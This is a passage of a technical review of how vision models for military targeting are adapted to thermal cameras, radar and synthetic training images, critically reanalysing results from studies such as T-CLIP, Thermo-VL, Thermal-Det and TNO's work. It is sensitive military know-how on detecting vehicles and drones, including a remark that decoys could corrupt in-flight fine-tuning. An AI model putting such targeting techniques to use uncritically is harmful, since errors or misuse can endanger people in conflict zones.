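One LoRA did nearly twice as well as DeCLIP, although DeCLIP trains every weight. That fits the idea that small datasets favour small changes, but the comparison isn't clean, since DeCLIP also has a different training objective and a lower learning rate. (The paper lists 737M trained values for each LoRA. CLIP models of this size have only about 150 million weights, so the M probably stands for thousands. Rank 8 on three matrices per layer would give exactly 737,280.)

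The second LoRA adds less than it appears to in the table, because the test gives the full system two captions per image and the single LoRA only one. Given only the scene caption, the full system scores 7.1% and the single LoRA 7.0%. Ranking the right caption first for 7.8% of images is better than it sounds, because street scenes resemble one another and a caption may fit several. The right caption was among the top hundred for 86% of images.

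The content of the captions is more worrying. Qwen2.5-VL received the colour photograph of each scene but not the thermal image, so it had to infer which engines were warm. Five experts rated a sample of 150 heat captions, and 84% passed. More than half of the 24 failures came from confusion about whether vehicles were moving or parked. A model trained on such captions may learn to report the heat a photograph suggests rather than the heat actually present, which is what an operator needs to know.

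### Thermo-VL and the frozen language model

Thushara and colleagues added a thermal camera to Molmo, an open vision-language model with 7 billion weights. They froze its image encoder and its language model, and gave it a second encoder for thermal images. This encoder had already practised on infrared pictures with 75% of each picture hidden, learning to fill in the missing parts. The researchers then trained only its last four blocks, one normalising layer and a module that merges the two images. The merging step is

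$$R^{\dagger} = R + \alpha \odot \Delta R$$

where $R$ holds the features of the photograph, patch by patch, and $\Delta R$ is a correction that depends on the thermal image, the photograph and the question. For each patch, $\alpha$ sets how much of the correction to add, from none to all. Training used 19,500 image pairs, some with artificial thermal images, and about 54,000 questions and answers. It took 34 hours on a single processor.

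On RGB-Th-Bench, the 29-scene test by Moshtaghi and colleagues, the score on questions with both a photograph and a thermal image rose from 60.84 to 69.15, or roughly 67 more correct answers out of 812. The score on questions with only a photograph stayed at 77.25 because, without a thermal image, there is no correction to add and the frozen Molmo gives the same answers as before. Thermal training therefore cannot worsen the model's results on photographs alone, which is valuable for an army that still needs the daytime camera.

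It is less clear whether the model became much better at reading thermal images. On a separate test by Thushara and colleagues, accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.0% with both images, but only from 81.2% to 82.2% with the thermal image alone. The original Molmo received the two images one after the other and had no training in combining them, so much of the gain may come from learning to use them together. Qwen2.5-VL, without this training, scored 67.3 on the two-image questions of RGB-Th-Bench, about 15 questions behind Thermo-VL.

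The researchers also trained all the blocks of the thermal encoder. Accuracy on the two-image questions fell from 89.0% to 86.5%, which they attributed to overfitting.

### Thermal-Det and the colour teacher

Thermal-Det starts as a copy of Grounding DINO and trains without hand-drawn boxes on thermal images. Ranasinghe and colleagues used over a million artificial thermal images and about 250,000 real pairs of colour and thermal pictures. On the real pairs, a frozen Grounding DINO was the teacher, and the student had to match its boxes, its image features and its confidence. (The class names for these pairs came partly from the datasets' own labels, so the training was not entirely label-free.)

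The table gives mAP on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. "With labels" means Grounding DINO after full fine-tuning on labelled thermal images.

| Dataset | Grounding DINO, zero-shot | Thermal-Det | Grounding DINO, with labels | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLIR-Aligned | 33.7 | 37.2 | 41.4 | 45% |
| LLVIP | 52.2 | 56.6 | 70.6 | 24% |
| Utokyo | 5.0 | 6.5 | 12.9 | 19% |
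| FLIR-V2 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 13% |
| SMOD | 13.5 | 15.2 | 27.4 | 12% |
| MFAD | 9.3 | 10.0 | 19.4 | 7% |
| CAMEL | 48.2 | 51.1 | 47.8 | – |

Thermal-Det beats the zero-shot detector on every dataset, but on most of them, fine-tuning on real labels gives a gain several times as large. The exception is CAMEL, where fine-tuning on labels made Grounding DINO slightly worse. We therefore can't meaningfully calculate what share of the gap between zero-shot and fine-tuned performance Thermal-Det closes on that dataset.

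Thermal-Det's score of 9.6 on FLIR-V2 is a mean that counts every class equally. It scores 36.6 on people and 35 on cars, but fails almost completely on motorcycles and traffic lights, at 0.6 each. With labels, Grounding DINO reached 51.2 on people.

Distillation from the colour teacher raised the score on FLIR-Aligned by 2.1 points in one experiment, about half the gain from training the detector together with a caption-writing language model. But the paper also reports that a detector trained only on the artificial images, without distillation, scored 37.2 on FLIR-Aligned, the same as the full system. It gives two different baseline scores for zero-shot Grounding DINO on that dataset, 33.7 in one table and 20.0 in another. The overall gain is probably real, since it appears on all seven datasets, but these figures don't show how much of it came from the teacher.

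### Learning curves

A learning curve plots accuracy against the number of labelled examples. Many such curves roughly follow

$$A(n) = A_\infty - k\,n^{-\beta}$$

where $A_\infty$ is the accuracy that no number of further examples of the same kind would exceed. Suppose $A_\infty$ is 70, $\beta$ is 0.5 and 1,000 labels give a score of 50. Then 4,000 labels give 60 and 16,000 give 65, because each fourfold increase halves the remaining distance. Labels that cost the same amount of work bring less and less.

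*Borrow from Anywhere* (2019) measures a detector's performance on thermal street scenes after training on a quarter of the FLIR dataset and on half. Its method converts each thermal image into an imitation colour photograph and gives the detector features from both, so that training on photographs from COCO carries over to thermal images.

| Class | Labelled objects in a quarter of the data | Score with a quarter | Score with half | Gain |
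|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 10,448 | 69.1 | 69.8 | 0.7 |
| People | 5,863 | 57.1 | 58.1 | 1.0 |
| Bicycles | 974 | 41.3 | 50.2 | 8.9 |

Doubling the number of labels barely improved detection of cars but greatly improved detection of bicycles. An army with thousands of labelled tanks would therefore probably gain more from 1,000 pictures of a rare jamming vehicle than from another 10,000 of tanks. Good pretraining also improves scores whatever the number of labels. A detector with borrowed features, trained on a quarter of the thermal data, beat an ordinary one trained on all of it. These detectors date from 2019, and two data points are weak evidence of a trend. A current foundation model may well need fewer labels to reach the same scores.

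The number of labels also doesn't show how varied they are. In *What Frame-Level Labels Can and Cannot Do for Small-UAV Point Detection*, Son, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to find small drones in thermal video. When they spread a similar number of labels over more videos, the detectors located the drones more often, as the formula for effective sample size would suggest. The labels are also quick to make, since they record only whether a frame contains a drone, and an annotator can mark a whole stretch of video at once. The network first learns to distinguish frames with drones from frames without. A final layer with 257 trained values then turns the network's frozen features into a map of likely positions. However, locating more drones didn't always mean better detection once the researchers limited false alarms.

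Lenhard and colleagues found something similar with drone detectors trained from scratch. They trained detectors on four other datasets and tested them on CST, a large thermal dataset. The smallest training set, with 18,460 frames, gave the best score, 42.6 at an IoU threshold of 0.25. A set with 49,741 frames gave 29.1. The smaller set keeps only 5 of the 30 frames in each second of video, which removes many near-copies. At stricter thresholds the order reverses, probably because annotators of the smaller set drew looser boxes.

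### Forgetting and distorted features

Fine-tuning can make a model worse at things it did well before. If the new images contain only people and cars, nothing in the training penalises a change that spoils "howitzer". In the tests on the STORE videos, extra training on civilian drone pictures improved detection from the air and damaged it on the ground. (LoRA limits such damage but doesn't rule it out, because the added matrices affect every input.)

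In an extreme case from *T-CLIP*, a LoRA for heat captions that started from the finished LoRA for scene captions ranked the right caption first in 0.8% of cases, compared with 2.1% for one trained from a fresh start. In the opposite order, the LoRA for scene captions scored 0.2%, compared with 7.0% from a fresh start. *T-CLIP* calls this catastrophic forgetting, which would lower the score on the captions used in the earlier stage, but it doesn't specify which captions these two tests used. If they used the later ones, the second round of training failed, perhaps for an ordinary reason such as a badly chosen learning rate.

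Fine-tuning can also distort features that were already good. In a toy model, suppose the score for "truck" is $v \times f$, where $f$ is the encoder's feature and $v$ is the weight of a new classifier. The pretrained encoder gives $f = 1$ for trucks in both summer and winter, so $v = 1$ would score both correctly. Training starts at $v = 0$, uses only winter images and adjusts both $v$ and $f_{\text{winter}}$ in small steps. It stops when their product is 1, at $v \approx 0.79$ and $f_{\text{winter}} \approx 1.27$. The summer feature is still 1 because training included no summer images, so a summer truck now scores 0.79 instead of 1.

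The remedy is to train the classifier first, with the encoder frozen. This raises $v$ to 1 and eliminates the error, so the features don't change when the encoder is unfrozen. In a real network, some error remains and the features still change, but usually less than they would without this step.

The military evidence on frozen features is mixed. In the snow tests by van Woerden and colleagues, training only a new classifier sometimes gave worse results than no training at all, while fine-tuning the whole model never did. A classifier trained on clean images can be fragile even when the encoder is left unchanged.

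Another remedy averages the old and new weights:

$$W_{\text{avg}} = (1-s)\,W_{\text{old}} + s\,W_{\text{new}}$$

With LoRA this comes to $W + sBA$, so a developer can adjust the strength of the adaptation with a single number. Setting $s = 0$ gives the original model and $s = 1$ the fine-tuned one. Values in between sometimes keep most of the new skill and lose little of the old. This isn't guaranteed, because a network's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights, and the developer needs labelled images from both domains to choose $s$. Mixing old images into the new training set takes more work but counters forgetting directly, since errors on the old images then count toward the training loss.

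### Another camera, another season

Gains from training on one thermal camera may not carry over to another, as the two-camera comparison by Lenhard and colleagues showed. On the second camera's images, a detector trained only on the first camera scored 45.9, and one trained only on the second scored 69.0. A detector trained on recordings from both cameras scored 61.9, closing 69% of the gap. On the first camera's images, the detector trained on both scored 69.2, compared with 62.5 for the one trained only on that camera. Mixed training is therefore a sensible default for a force with several cameras, although it can perform worse on one of them than training on that camera alone.

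Caption search transferred better to new datasets. On a third thermal dataset, FMB, the model in *T-CLIP* ranked the correct caption in the top ten for 53.7% of images after training on FMB itself, 42.1% after training on KAIST and 37.5% after training on FLIR. Unadapted CLIP reached 17.5% with scene captions, so training on KAIST closed about two thirds of the gap between unadapted CLIP and the model trained on FMB. Training on all three datasets gave 65.4%, better than FMB alone. Matching a picture to a description of a street requires less precision than drawing a box around a distant drone, which may explain much of the difference.

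A change of season can similarly reduce accuracy, even when the equipment stays the same. Fine-tuning images from January show warm engines on frozen ground. In July the ground at noon may be hotter than the vehicle, and a model that learned to detect a bright patch on a dark field will rely on the wrong pattern. Testing on images from the same January flights would not reveal this problem.

### Adaptation during use

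Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, based only on the incoming images. It appeals to armies because they get plenty of images from the front but hardly any labels. It might correct faults like one in a recording described by Lenhard and colleagues, where the camera's contrast changed abruptly, apparently through automatic gain control, and the detector lost a drone that was still in plain view.

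The mildest form changes only the normalisation. Many convolutional detectors contain layers that compute

$$\hat{x} = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ from the training images. Say that these are 100 and 20, and that a new camera delivers values with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. A warm engine at 70 then comes out as −1.5, colder than average. With the new camera's own mean and standard deviation it comes out as +2, clearly warm. But the correction follows whatever is in view. Over an empty field, the standard deviation reflects little except sensor noise, and dividing by it magnifies the noise until it may look like objects.

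A bolder form makes the model more certain of its answers. It adjusts some weights to reduce the entropy of the predictions, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is high when the probabilities are evenly spread and zero when one class has them all. For two classes, let $p$ be the probability of "tank" and $s = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Then

$$\frac{dH}{ds} = -s\,p\,(1-p)$$

so reducing the entropy pushes $s$ further from zero, on whichever side it already lies. If the image shows a lorry and the model gives 60% to "tank", adaptation may raise that to 95%. The entropy falls from 0.67 to 0.20, which counts as success, and the answer is now confidently wrong.

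Strengthening a model's existing predictions can help because all the images share the same weights. If most predictions tend toward the correct answer, the weight update that strengthens them may also improve the doubtful ones, but if most tend toward the wrong answer, the update makes the correct ones worse. The method is therefore safest when the domain shift is mild, which is also when adaptation is least needed.

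Self-training, in which a model's confident detections become labels for further training, has the same flaw, but it is harder to notice. The detector that Lenhard and colleagues trained on CST missed 64% of the drones in another thermal dataset, although about 97% of its boxes were correct at the chosen confidence setting. If it had labelled that footage for its own retraining, someone checking the boxes would have found few errors, but nearly two thirds of the drones would have entered the training set as background.

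Labels from an independent source, such as a second sensor or a later, closer view of the same vehicle, avoid this circularity. Son and colleagues use a more modest correction that doesn't change the model's weights. They run the detector on frames known to contain no drone and set the alarm threshold so that only 5% of those frames trigger an alarm. Someone has to confirm that the frames are empty, and the rule doesn't guarantee the same false-alarm rate in a new scene.

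If a drone's model is fine-tuned on images collected in flight, an enemy could influence its training by placing decoys along the drone's daily route. A model that keeps changing in flight also no longer matches the one evaluators tested, so operators need at least a stored copy of the original weights and a rule for when to restore them.

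## Synthetic training images

Fine-tuning needs images from the new domain, but there may be hardly any for a new thermal camera or a rare enemy vehicle. Developers can make their own by rendering scenes from 3D models, as computer games do, or by using an image generator, which can turn a colour photograph into an imitation thermal image or draw a new picture from a text description. Labelling takes little work with either method, because a rendering program can record where it places a tank, and a translated photograph can keep the bounding boxes of the original.

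Synthetic images never quite match recorded ones. In *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning*, Heslinga, Fokkinga and colleagues call this difference the reality gap and discuss two ways to narrow it. One is to improve fidelity, or how closely the simulated images resemble what the sensor records, and the other is to increase variation, or how much of the range of real conditions they cover. Fidelity is expensive, and more of it does not reliably produce a better model, though the evidence they cite for the latter comes from education.

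### Rendering and domain randomization

A 3D model of a tank is a mesh of small flat surfaces, each with a material. A rendering program puts the mesh in a scene, positions a virtual camera, calculates how much light, heat or radar energy each surface sends towards it, and adds the sensor's blur and noise. It saves the image with the tank's bounding box and class label, then changes some settings and repeats the process.

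If the settings hardly change, the detector learns shortcuts. When every simulated tank stands on asphalt, for instance, asphalt becomes a clue to tanks. Domain randomization draws the settings at random for each image, so that training minimises the average error over all of them:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi)}\big[\,\ell\big(h_\theta(R(s,\xi)),\; y(s,\xi)\big)\big]$$

Here $R(s,\xi)$ is the image of scene $s$ rendered with settings $\xi$, $y$ is its label, $h_\theta$ is the detector with weights $\theta$, and $\ell$ measures its error. A detector can keep this average low only by relying on features that persist across all settings. Some settings may be absurd, such as a purple tank. The hope is that the detector will then handle a real image as one more variation. But this works only for what the renderer varies. If it gives every tank an evenly warm hull, the detector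 will not learn what a hot exhaust looks like from random fog and noise.

*Combining simulated data, foundation models, and few real samples*, by Heslinga, Eker and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, measures how much variation in synthetic training images matters. The team rendered 12,000 colour images of 15 military vehicle types, including the Leopard and T-90 tanks, from 3D models supplied by the Dutch defence ministry. A second, less varied set of the same size had four backgrounds instead of 100, three distances instead of a continuous range from 10 to 100 metres, and vehicles rotated only in quarter turns. The table gives mAP on 449 real photographs for Mask R-CNN, an older detector, and for Grounding DINO.

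| Training images | Mask R-CNN | Grounding DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, low variation | 19.2 | 23.3 |
| Simulation, full variation | 33.8 | 33.7 |
| 2 photographs per type | 27.2 | 23.7 |
| 2 photographs per type and full simulation | 55.9 | 52.9 |
| 8 photographs per type | 55.4 | 64.0 |
| 24 photographs per type | 72.2 | 85.6 |
| 24 photographs per type and full simulation | 76.2 | 90.1 |

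Variation alone added 14.6 points for Mask R-CNN. Training on both simulated images and a few photographs gave a score nearly equal to the sum of the scores from training on each separately. Still, 12,000 simulated images and two photographs per type did no better than eight photographs per type. The simulated images therefore replaced about six photographs per type, or 90 in all, for Mask R-CNN, and fewer for Grounding DINO.

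The same result looks better as a share of the gap closed. Simulation closed 64% of the gap between training on two photographs per type and training on 24 for Mask R-CNN, and 47% for Grounding DINO. These shares are somewhat generous because 24 photographs is a low standard for real training. Anyone can find 90 more photographs of well-known vehicles on the web in an afternoon, but 90 thermal images of a new Russian jamming vehicle would be much harder to get, so simulation might be worth the effort there.

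### Rendered drones for a thermal camera

In *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026) used rendering to create training images for a thermal camera that monitors the sky for drones. They started with 1,751 landscape photographs from the web. A captioning model described each photograph, and the image generator FLUX used the descriptions to produce backgrounds that look like thermal images. The researchers discarded the failed backgrounds, leaving 1,362.

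The researchers then used the 3D program Blender to place up to three drones in front of a random piece of a random background, at random positions and angles, with random fog, lens settings and lighting. They made the drones glow to imitate heat, varying the strength at random but raising it on dark backgrounds to keep the drones visible. They then added noise and blur to some of the images. The result was 20,000 scenes with 29,945 labelled drones.

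Three families of detectors, all pretrained on COCO photographs, were trained further. The test set had 3,000 real thermal images. The table shows mAP, averaged over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, for the large version of the first two detectors and the only version of the third.

| Detector | 20,000 synthetic images | 100 real images | Synthetic, then real |
|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | 46.3 | 69.8 | 71.3 |
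| YOLOv13 | 38.2 | 59.3 | 65.6 |
| Faster R-CNN | 28.7 | 1.2 | 36.4 |

Detectors in the two newer families scored more than 20 points higher when trained on 100 real images than on 20,000 synthetic ones. Training on both gave the best results in all nine detector versions, but for the eight newer ones the gain over real images alone was only 1.5 to 6.3 points. The older Faster R-CNN learned almost nothing from the real images, possibly because thirty passes through 100 images in batches of 16 adjust the weights only about 190 times.

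Liiv and colleagues did each training run only once. For the two newer model families, they also appear to have chosen the best checkpoint using the same 3,000 images they used for scoring. RF-DETR's 1.5-point gain could therefore be due to chance, although chance is unlikely to explain a gain in all nine versions. The researchers used only 100 of the 2,700 real training images they had collected, so there is no score for training on the full real set, and the share of the gap closed by synthetic images is unknown.

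The table understates how well the detector trained only on synthetic images found drones. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, RF-DETR scored 88.0 after synthetic training and 97.2 after training on real images. Much of the synthetic-trained model's deficit at stricter thresholds must therefore come from badly fitting boxes. The boxes may fit badly partly because the typical rendered drone was about 20 pixels long, while the typical drone in the test set was 43 pixels long.

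The researchers also compared the rendered images with real thermal ones. A real drone has warm and cool parts, while the rendered drones were nearly uniform silhouettes. By one measure of how unevenly brightness changes within the box around the drone, the real drones scored more than four times as high. The renderer also lacked automatic gain control, which stretches the contrast of real thermal images. The rendered backgrounds were too detailed, with sharp foliage and terrain that a thermal camera would often blur.

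The 3D models were of the DJI Inspire, Mavic and Phantom, and the test images showed drones from the same three product lines. The scores therefore don't measure how much the rendering would help a developer prepare for a drone that nobody had modelled.

Liiv and colleagues added 19,875 colour photographs of birds to the synthetic set because birds resemble drones in size and outline. Before any training on real thermal images, this raised the score of every detector version, with RF-DETR's rising from 46.3 to 52.2. At the looser threshold, however, RF-DETR's score fell from 88.0 to 83.9. Bird images are usually included to prevent false alarms, but the test images contained no birds, so the study could not measure that benefit.

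### Simulated radar images

A radar image depends mainly on the vehicle's shape and materials and on the viewing angle. A good 3D model contains the shape and materials, and the developer can choose the angle. Recent engine use changes a vehicle's thermal image but hardly affects its radar image. Simulation should therefore work better for synthetic aperture radar than for thermal cameras, and the results fit that expectation.

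Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, trained classifiers for ten vehicle types without any real images. They downloaded one ready-made 3D model per type and gave its surfaces generic materials. They then simulated a view for every half degree around each vehicle at three downward angles, for a total of 21,600 images per simulator.

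The synthetic images came from two simulators that simplify the physics in different ways. MOCEM, developed for the French defence ministry, searches the vehicle's 3D model for the shapes that dominate radar echoes, such as flat plates and right-angled corners, and calculates each echo with a formula. Salsa follows rays as they bounce off the vehicle up to five times and adds up the signals that return to the radar.

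Domain randomization varies different properties in radar images than in photographs. On each pass through the data, the training program varied the resolution, the ground echo, the noise and the vehicle's position in the image. It also randomly deleted some of the vehicle's brightest dots so that the classifier could not depend on one or two strong echoes, which an open hatch or a turned turret may remove on a real vehicle.

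Accuracy on real images from MSTAR, a public American collection, was 80.6% after training on MOCEM's synthetic images, 86.4% after training on Salsa's and 87.9% after training on both. Nearly everything except the simulator was the same, so the choice of simplification changed accuracy by almost six points. The classifier did worst on the T-72, which it identified correctly 76.1% of the time and mistook for a T-62 20.4% of the time. If the two tanks count as one class, overall accuracy is 92.1%.

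Camus and colleagues give a good reason to distrust higher figures. Earlier classifiers reached about 95% accuracy on a dataset called SAMPLE after training only on its simulated images. But SAMPLE's creators had used detailed knowledge of the vehicles in the real images to make the simulated ones match, and the images cover only 70 of the 360 degrees around each vehicle. Accuracy fell to 66% in a slightly harder test. The 87.9% achieved with ready-made models is more useful because militaries can't inspect an enemy's tanks to adjust their simulations.

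The result still slightly overstates the method's performance, because the simulators reproduced the known resolution and noise of the MSTAR radar and the task was only to name a vehicle, which is easier than finding one in a large scene. The paper includes no classifier trained on real images for comparison, so the share of the gap closed again can't be calculated. Camus and colleagues mention similar results on another radar with other vehicles, in a trial where the developers never saw the test images, but they give no figures.

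### How an image generator works

Most current image generators are diffusion models, which start from random noise and turn it into a picture in small steps. In the variant behind FLUX, training mixes a real image $x$ with noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon$$

The network receives the mixture $x_t$, the value of $t$ and a description of the image, and learns to predict $\epsilon - x$, the direction from the image to the noise. To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise at $t = 1$ and moves against the predicted direction, step by step, until $t = 0$.

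Take a single pixel with a true value of 0.8 and noise of −0.4. Halfway, at $t = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.2 and the direction is −1.2. Moving back by half of −1.2 gives 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8, the original value. In practice many images could lie behind the same noisy mixture, so the network predicts an average direction, and a definite picture takes shape over 20 or 30 steps. Another starting noise, set by a number called the seed, leads to another picture. (The programs work on a compressed version of the image, but the principle is the same.)

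Text prompts give little control over the shape of objects in a generated image. A module called ControlNet adds this control by giving the generator an image as a second input, such as a drawing of a vehicle's edges. Training changes only the module's weights and leaves the generator's fixed.

### Vehicle pictures from eight photographs

General image generators draw specific military vehicles badly. In *Class-specific diffusion models improve military object detection in a low-data domain*, Fokkinga, van Woerden and colleagues (2026) therefore fine-tuned FLUX with a separate LoRA for each of TNO's 15 vehicle types, using 8 or 24 captioned photographs per type. GPT-4 then wrote new scene descriptions, and the 15 adapted generators produced 150 images each. Grounding DINO, prompted with "military vehicle", drew the bounding boxes. It did not need to distinguish between types such as the Boxer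 and the Fennek, because each generator drew only one type.

The pictures looked realistic but lacked variety. FLUX tended to show the vehicle from the front or slightly from the side, whatever angle the description specified. The researchers therefore made a second set with ControlNet, using edges from rendered 3D models to set the pose.

The table gives RF-DETR's score on real photographs at an IoU threshold of 0.5. For the share of the gap closed, $Z$ is the score with 8 photographs per type and $F$ is the score with 24, so 100% means the synthetic images raised the score as much as the other 16 photographs per type did.

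| Training images | With 8 photographs per type | Share of the gap closed | With 24 photographs per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 62.9 | 0% | 83.1 |
| And generated images | 70.9 | 40% | 85.9 |
| And edge-guided generated images | 76.0 | 65% | 88.2 |
| And 3D renderings | 77.8 | 74% | 87.9 |
| And both renderings and edge-guided images | 82.7 | 98% | 89.3 |

In the eight-photograph case, training on generated images alone scored 48.8, compared with 62.9 for training on the photographs from which the generator had learned. The generated images are poor copies of the vehicle in those photographs, but they add FLUX's general knowledge of dust, light and terrain. If none of the photographs shows the back of the vehicle, the generator has to invent it. Edge maps help because they supply shape information from a 3D model, but using them gives up one of the method's advantages, that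 it needs no such model.

The detector in the "eight-photograph" column depended on 18 real photographs per type, because the researchers used a further ten per type, 150 in all, to choose the best stage of training. All the images were colour pictures from the web, mostly close-ups in which the vehicle is easy to find. Nearly all of the improvement was in naming vehicles. The paper reports no results for thermal images or for vehicles 7 pixels high.

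### From colour photographs to infrared

Colour drone footage is plentiful, and much of it is labelled. *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains* (Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues, 2026) tests whether translating such footage into infrared makes it useful for training a thermal detector. It is the most informative of TNO's studies about how much lost performance synthetic data recovers, because the researchers also trained on real infrared images from the target domain. This provides $F$, which most other work omits.

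The researchers used five drone datasets in which every colour image has a matching thermal one. They trained the translation programs and a basic thermal vehicle detector, RF-DETR, on three of them, the source domains. The other two, Kust4K and VTUAV, were the target domains. Kust4K resembles the source datasets, but the drones in VTUAV flew at only 5 to 20 metres, so vehicles look much larger. The translation programs never trained on thermal images from either target dataset.

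For each target dataset, the researchers translated its colour training images into infrared, kept the vehicle bounding boxes and added the translated images to the detector's training set. They then tested the detector on real thermal images from the same dataset. They repeated each training run three times, and the table shows the mean mAP.

| Added to the training set | Kust4K | Share of the gap closed | VTUAV | Share of the gap closed |
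|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50.8 | 0% | 25.6 | 0% |
| Colour images, unchanged | 57.1 | 38% | 30.1 | 17% |
| Grayscale versions | 59.3 | 51% | 33.7 | 30% |
| pix2pixHD | 56.3 | 33% | 32.0 | 24% |
| FLUX.2 image editor with LoRA | 46.3 | −27% | 21.1 | −17% |
| FLUX.1 with ControlNet, three seeds | 57.1 | 38% | 39.3 | 51% |
| Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, three seeds | 60.1 | 56% | 38.4 | 48% |
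| Stable Diffusion with ControlNet, three styles | 59.3 | 51% | 40.6 | 56% |
| Grayscale and Stable Diffusion, one seed | 62.4 | 69% | 40.2 | 55% |
| Grayscale and Stable Diffusion, three styles | 61.2 | 62% | 41.6 | 60% |
| Real infrared images | 67.5 | 100% | 52.3 | 100% |

With three seeds, Stable Diffusion recovered 9.3 points of the 16.7-point gap on Kust4K (56%) and 12.8 of 26.7 on VTUAV (48%). The best combinations with grayscale images recovered 69% on Kust4K and 60% on VTUAV, but they used different recipes. A developer choosing one recipe in advance would have recovered either 69% on Kust4K and 55% on VTUAV, or 62% and 60%.

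During training, each image came with a prompt naming its dataset, so the generator learned three infrared styles. The researchers then translated each new photograph into all three. One style happened to resemble images from VTUAV's camera, which probably explains why the styles helped on VTUAV but not on Kust4K.

#### Why grayscale did so well

Converting colour photographs to grayscale takes one line of code and adds no thermal information, yet on Kust4K it gained 8.5 points, compared with 9.3 for Stable Diffusion with three seeds. The 0.8-point difference is about as large as the variation between repeated runs. On VTUAV, the less familiar dataset, grayscale gained 8.1 points and Stable Diffusion 12.8, so translating the images made more of a difference there.

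Eker and colleagues offer a convincing explanation. The detector had already learned what vehicles look like in infrared from the source datasets, and the translators had learned from the same images, so the detector could learn little more about heat from translated pictures. The new information in the target images was the streets, the angles and the apparent size of the vehicles, which grayscale pictures show just as well. The training procedure may also have helped. It inverted images at random to prepare the detector for both white-hot and black-hot displays, and a detector that recognizes both bright and dark vehicles should have less trouble with a grayscale photograph.

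The abstract's claim that synthetic infrared "consistently improves" on colour and grayscale images is true of Stable Diffusion at best. The older translator pix2pixHD scored below grayscale on both datasets, and FLUX.1 did so on Kust4K. In any study of synthetic thermal images that lacks a grayscale comparison, gains attributed to the generator may have come from the scenes.

#### The editor that moved the vehicles

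Adding images from the FLUX.2 image editor, adapted with a LoRA and prompted to convert drone images to thermal infrared, lowered the score by 4.5 points on both datasets compared with adding no synthetic images. The images looked plausible, and in a dark scene they kept the vehicles more visible than the other translators' images did. But the editor sometimes moved vehicles, while the bounding boxes still marked their positions in the original photograph.

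Suppose a car is 20 pixels long and the editor shifts it 8 pixels along the road. The old box and the car then share 12 of the 28 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.43. This example trains the detector to identify part of the car and a stretch of asphalt as a vehicle. A person viewing the translated images without the boxes would probably notice nothing wrong.

An almost identical approach had worked elsewhere. In *Few-Shot LoRA Adaptation of a Flow-Matching Foundation Model for Cross-Spectral Object Detection*, Clouser, Khezeli and Kalantari (2026) adapted a related editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, with only 100 pairs of colour and thermal images from KAIST, the target domain itself. They trained 15 versions of the LoRA and used another 50 pairs to choose the one whose output looked most like the real thermal image. Versions with a closer match also produced better detectors. The worst version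 distorted the shapes of objects.

They used the chosen version to convert colour images from two other datasets into the KAIST style and added 400 or 500 of them to 800 real thermal images. At an IoU threshold of 0.5, a small YOLO detector's pedestrian score rose from 50 to 54, but a second detector, DETR, did not improve. In a similar test with radar images of bridges and harbours, training on 1,600 real images gave a score of 19, training on 5,000 synthetic images gave 18, and training on both sets gave 25.

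Pairs from the target domain may have made the difference, but the two studies also used different versions of the editor, and one involved pedestrians seen from a car while the other involved vehicles seen from a drone. Checking 15 versions against real pairs may also have eliminated any that moved objects. The 100 pairs needed no labels, so an army could collect them in one flight with two cameras side by side, provided that the drone can reach the area.

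#### How far the figures carry over

The gap in TNO's study is narrower than the one between web photographs and thermal images. Even the detector in the "nothing" row had trained on thermal images from three other datasets, so the 56% and 48% are shares of the performance it lost when moved to another camera and place.

The colour images also matched the test unusually well, because they came from the same dataset and people had checked their bounding boxes by hand. A developer who lacks thermal images of a front line may also lack labelled colour images of it, and would then have to use pictures of somewhere else. How much of the gap those pictures would close is unknown.

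Night scenes are also under-represented. The researchers had to align each colour image with its thermal partner, and the software failed most often on dark photographs, which they dropped. Clouser and colleagues excluded night scenes because the image editor might add false content to dark areas. Translation therefore works best by day, as does distillation from a colour camera.

### What a generator cannot know

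A colour photograph of a parked lorry looks the same whether its engine stopped five minutes ago or last week. The thermal images would be quite different. If $c$ is the colour photograph, $v$ the thermal image and $h$ the vehicle's thermal history, then

$$P(v \mid c) = \sum_h P(v \mid c, h)\,P(h \mid c)$$

The photograph contains very little information about $h$, so a translator's output reflects the histories that were common in its training data. If 80% of the lorries in that data had been driving, it will give about 80% of similar lorries a warm bonnet, even if they have been parked under a net since the day before. The 80% is hypothetical, but about 95% of the image pairs in TNO's source data came from a single dataset. Using several seeds produces both warm and cold lorries, but still in roughly the same proportions as the training data. A program like pix2pixHD produces nearly the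 same image from a given photograph every time.

A renderer can do better here because its developer sets the vehicle's history. It can simulate a tank that has idled for ten minutes on a cold night and, unlike a translator, can label the image "engine running". But the developer first has to know where the engine and exhaust are, how hot they get and how fast the armour cools. An army can measure this on its own vehicles but has to guess for a new enemy vehicle. Randomising the guess will at best train the detector to accept many heat patterns, without identifying the right one. Liiv and colleagues did not attempt a heat simulation even for commercial drones, and suggest it as future work.

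Behaviour is harder still to simulate, because simulated people do only what an animator, a motion recording or a set of rules makes them do. *On the use of simulated data for target recognition and mission planning* mentions that a simulation could vary how fast soldiers move. But it will not include a soldier who hears a drone, stops and presses himself against a tree trunk until it has gone, unless somebody has seen that happen and built it in. Image generators have the same limitation, though it is harder to notice. A generator asked for soldiers under drone attack will combine what published pictures and films show of such scenes, and the result may look convincing to someone who has never been in one.

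## Accuracy in tests and in the field

Developers usually shuffle their labelled images, whether recorded or synthetic, train a detector on most of them and test it on the rest. The score measures how well the detector handles more images of the same kind, but an army needs to know how well it will work later, in places that nobody has filmed yet.

### What a test should hold out

A test with $n$ independent images and a measured accuracy of $a$ has a random error of about

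$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

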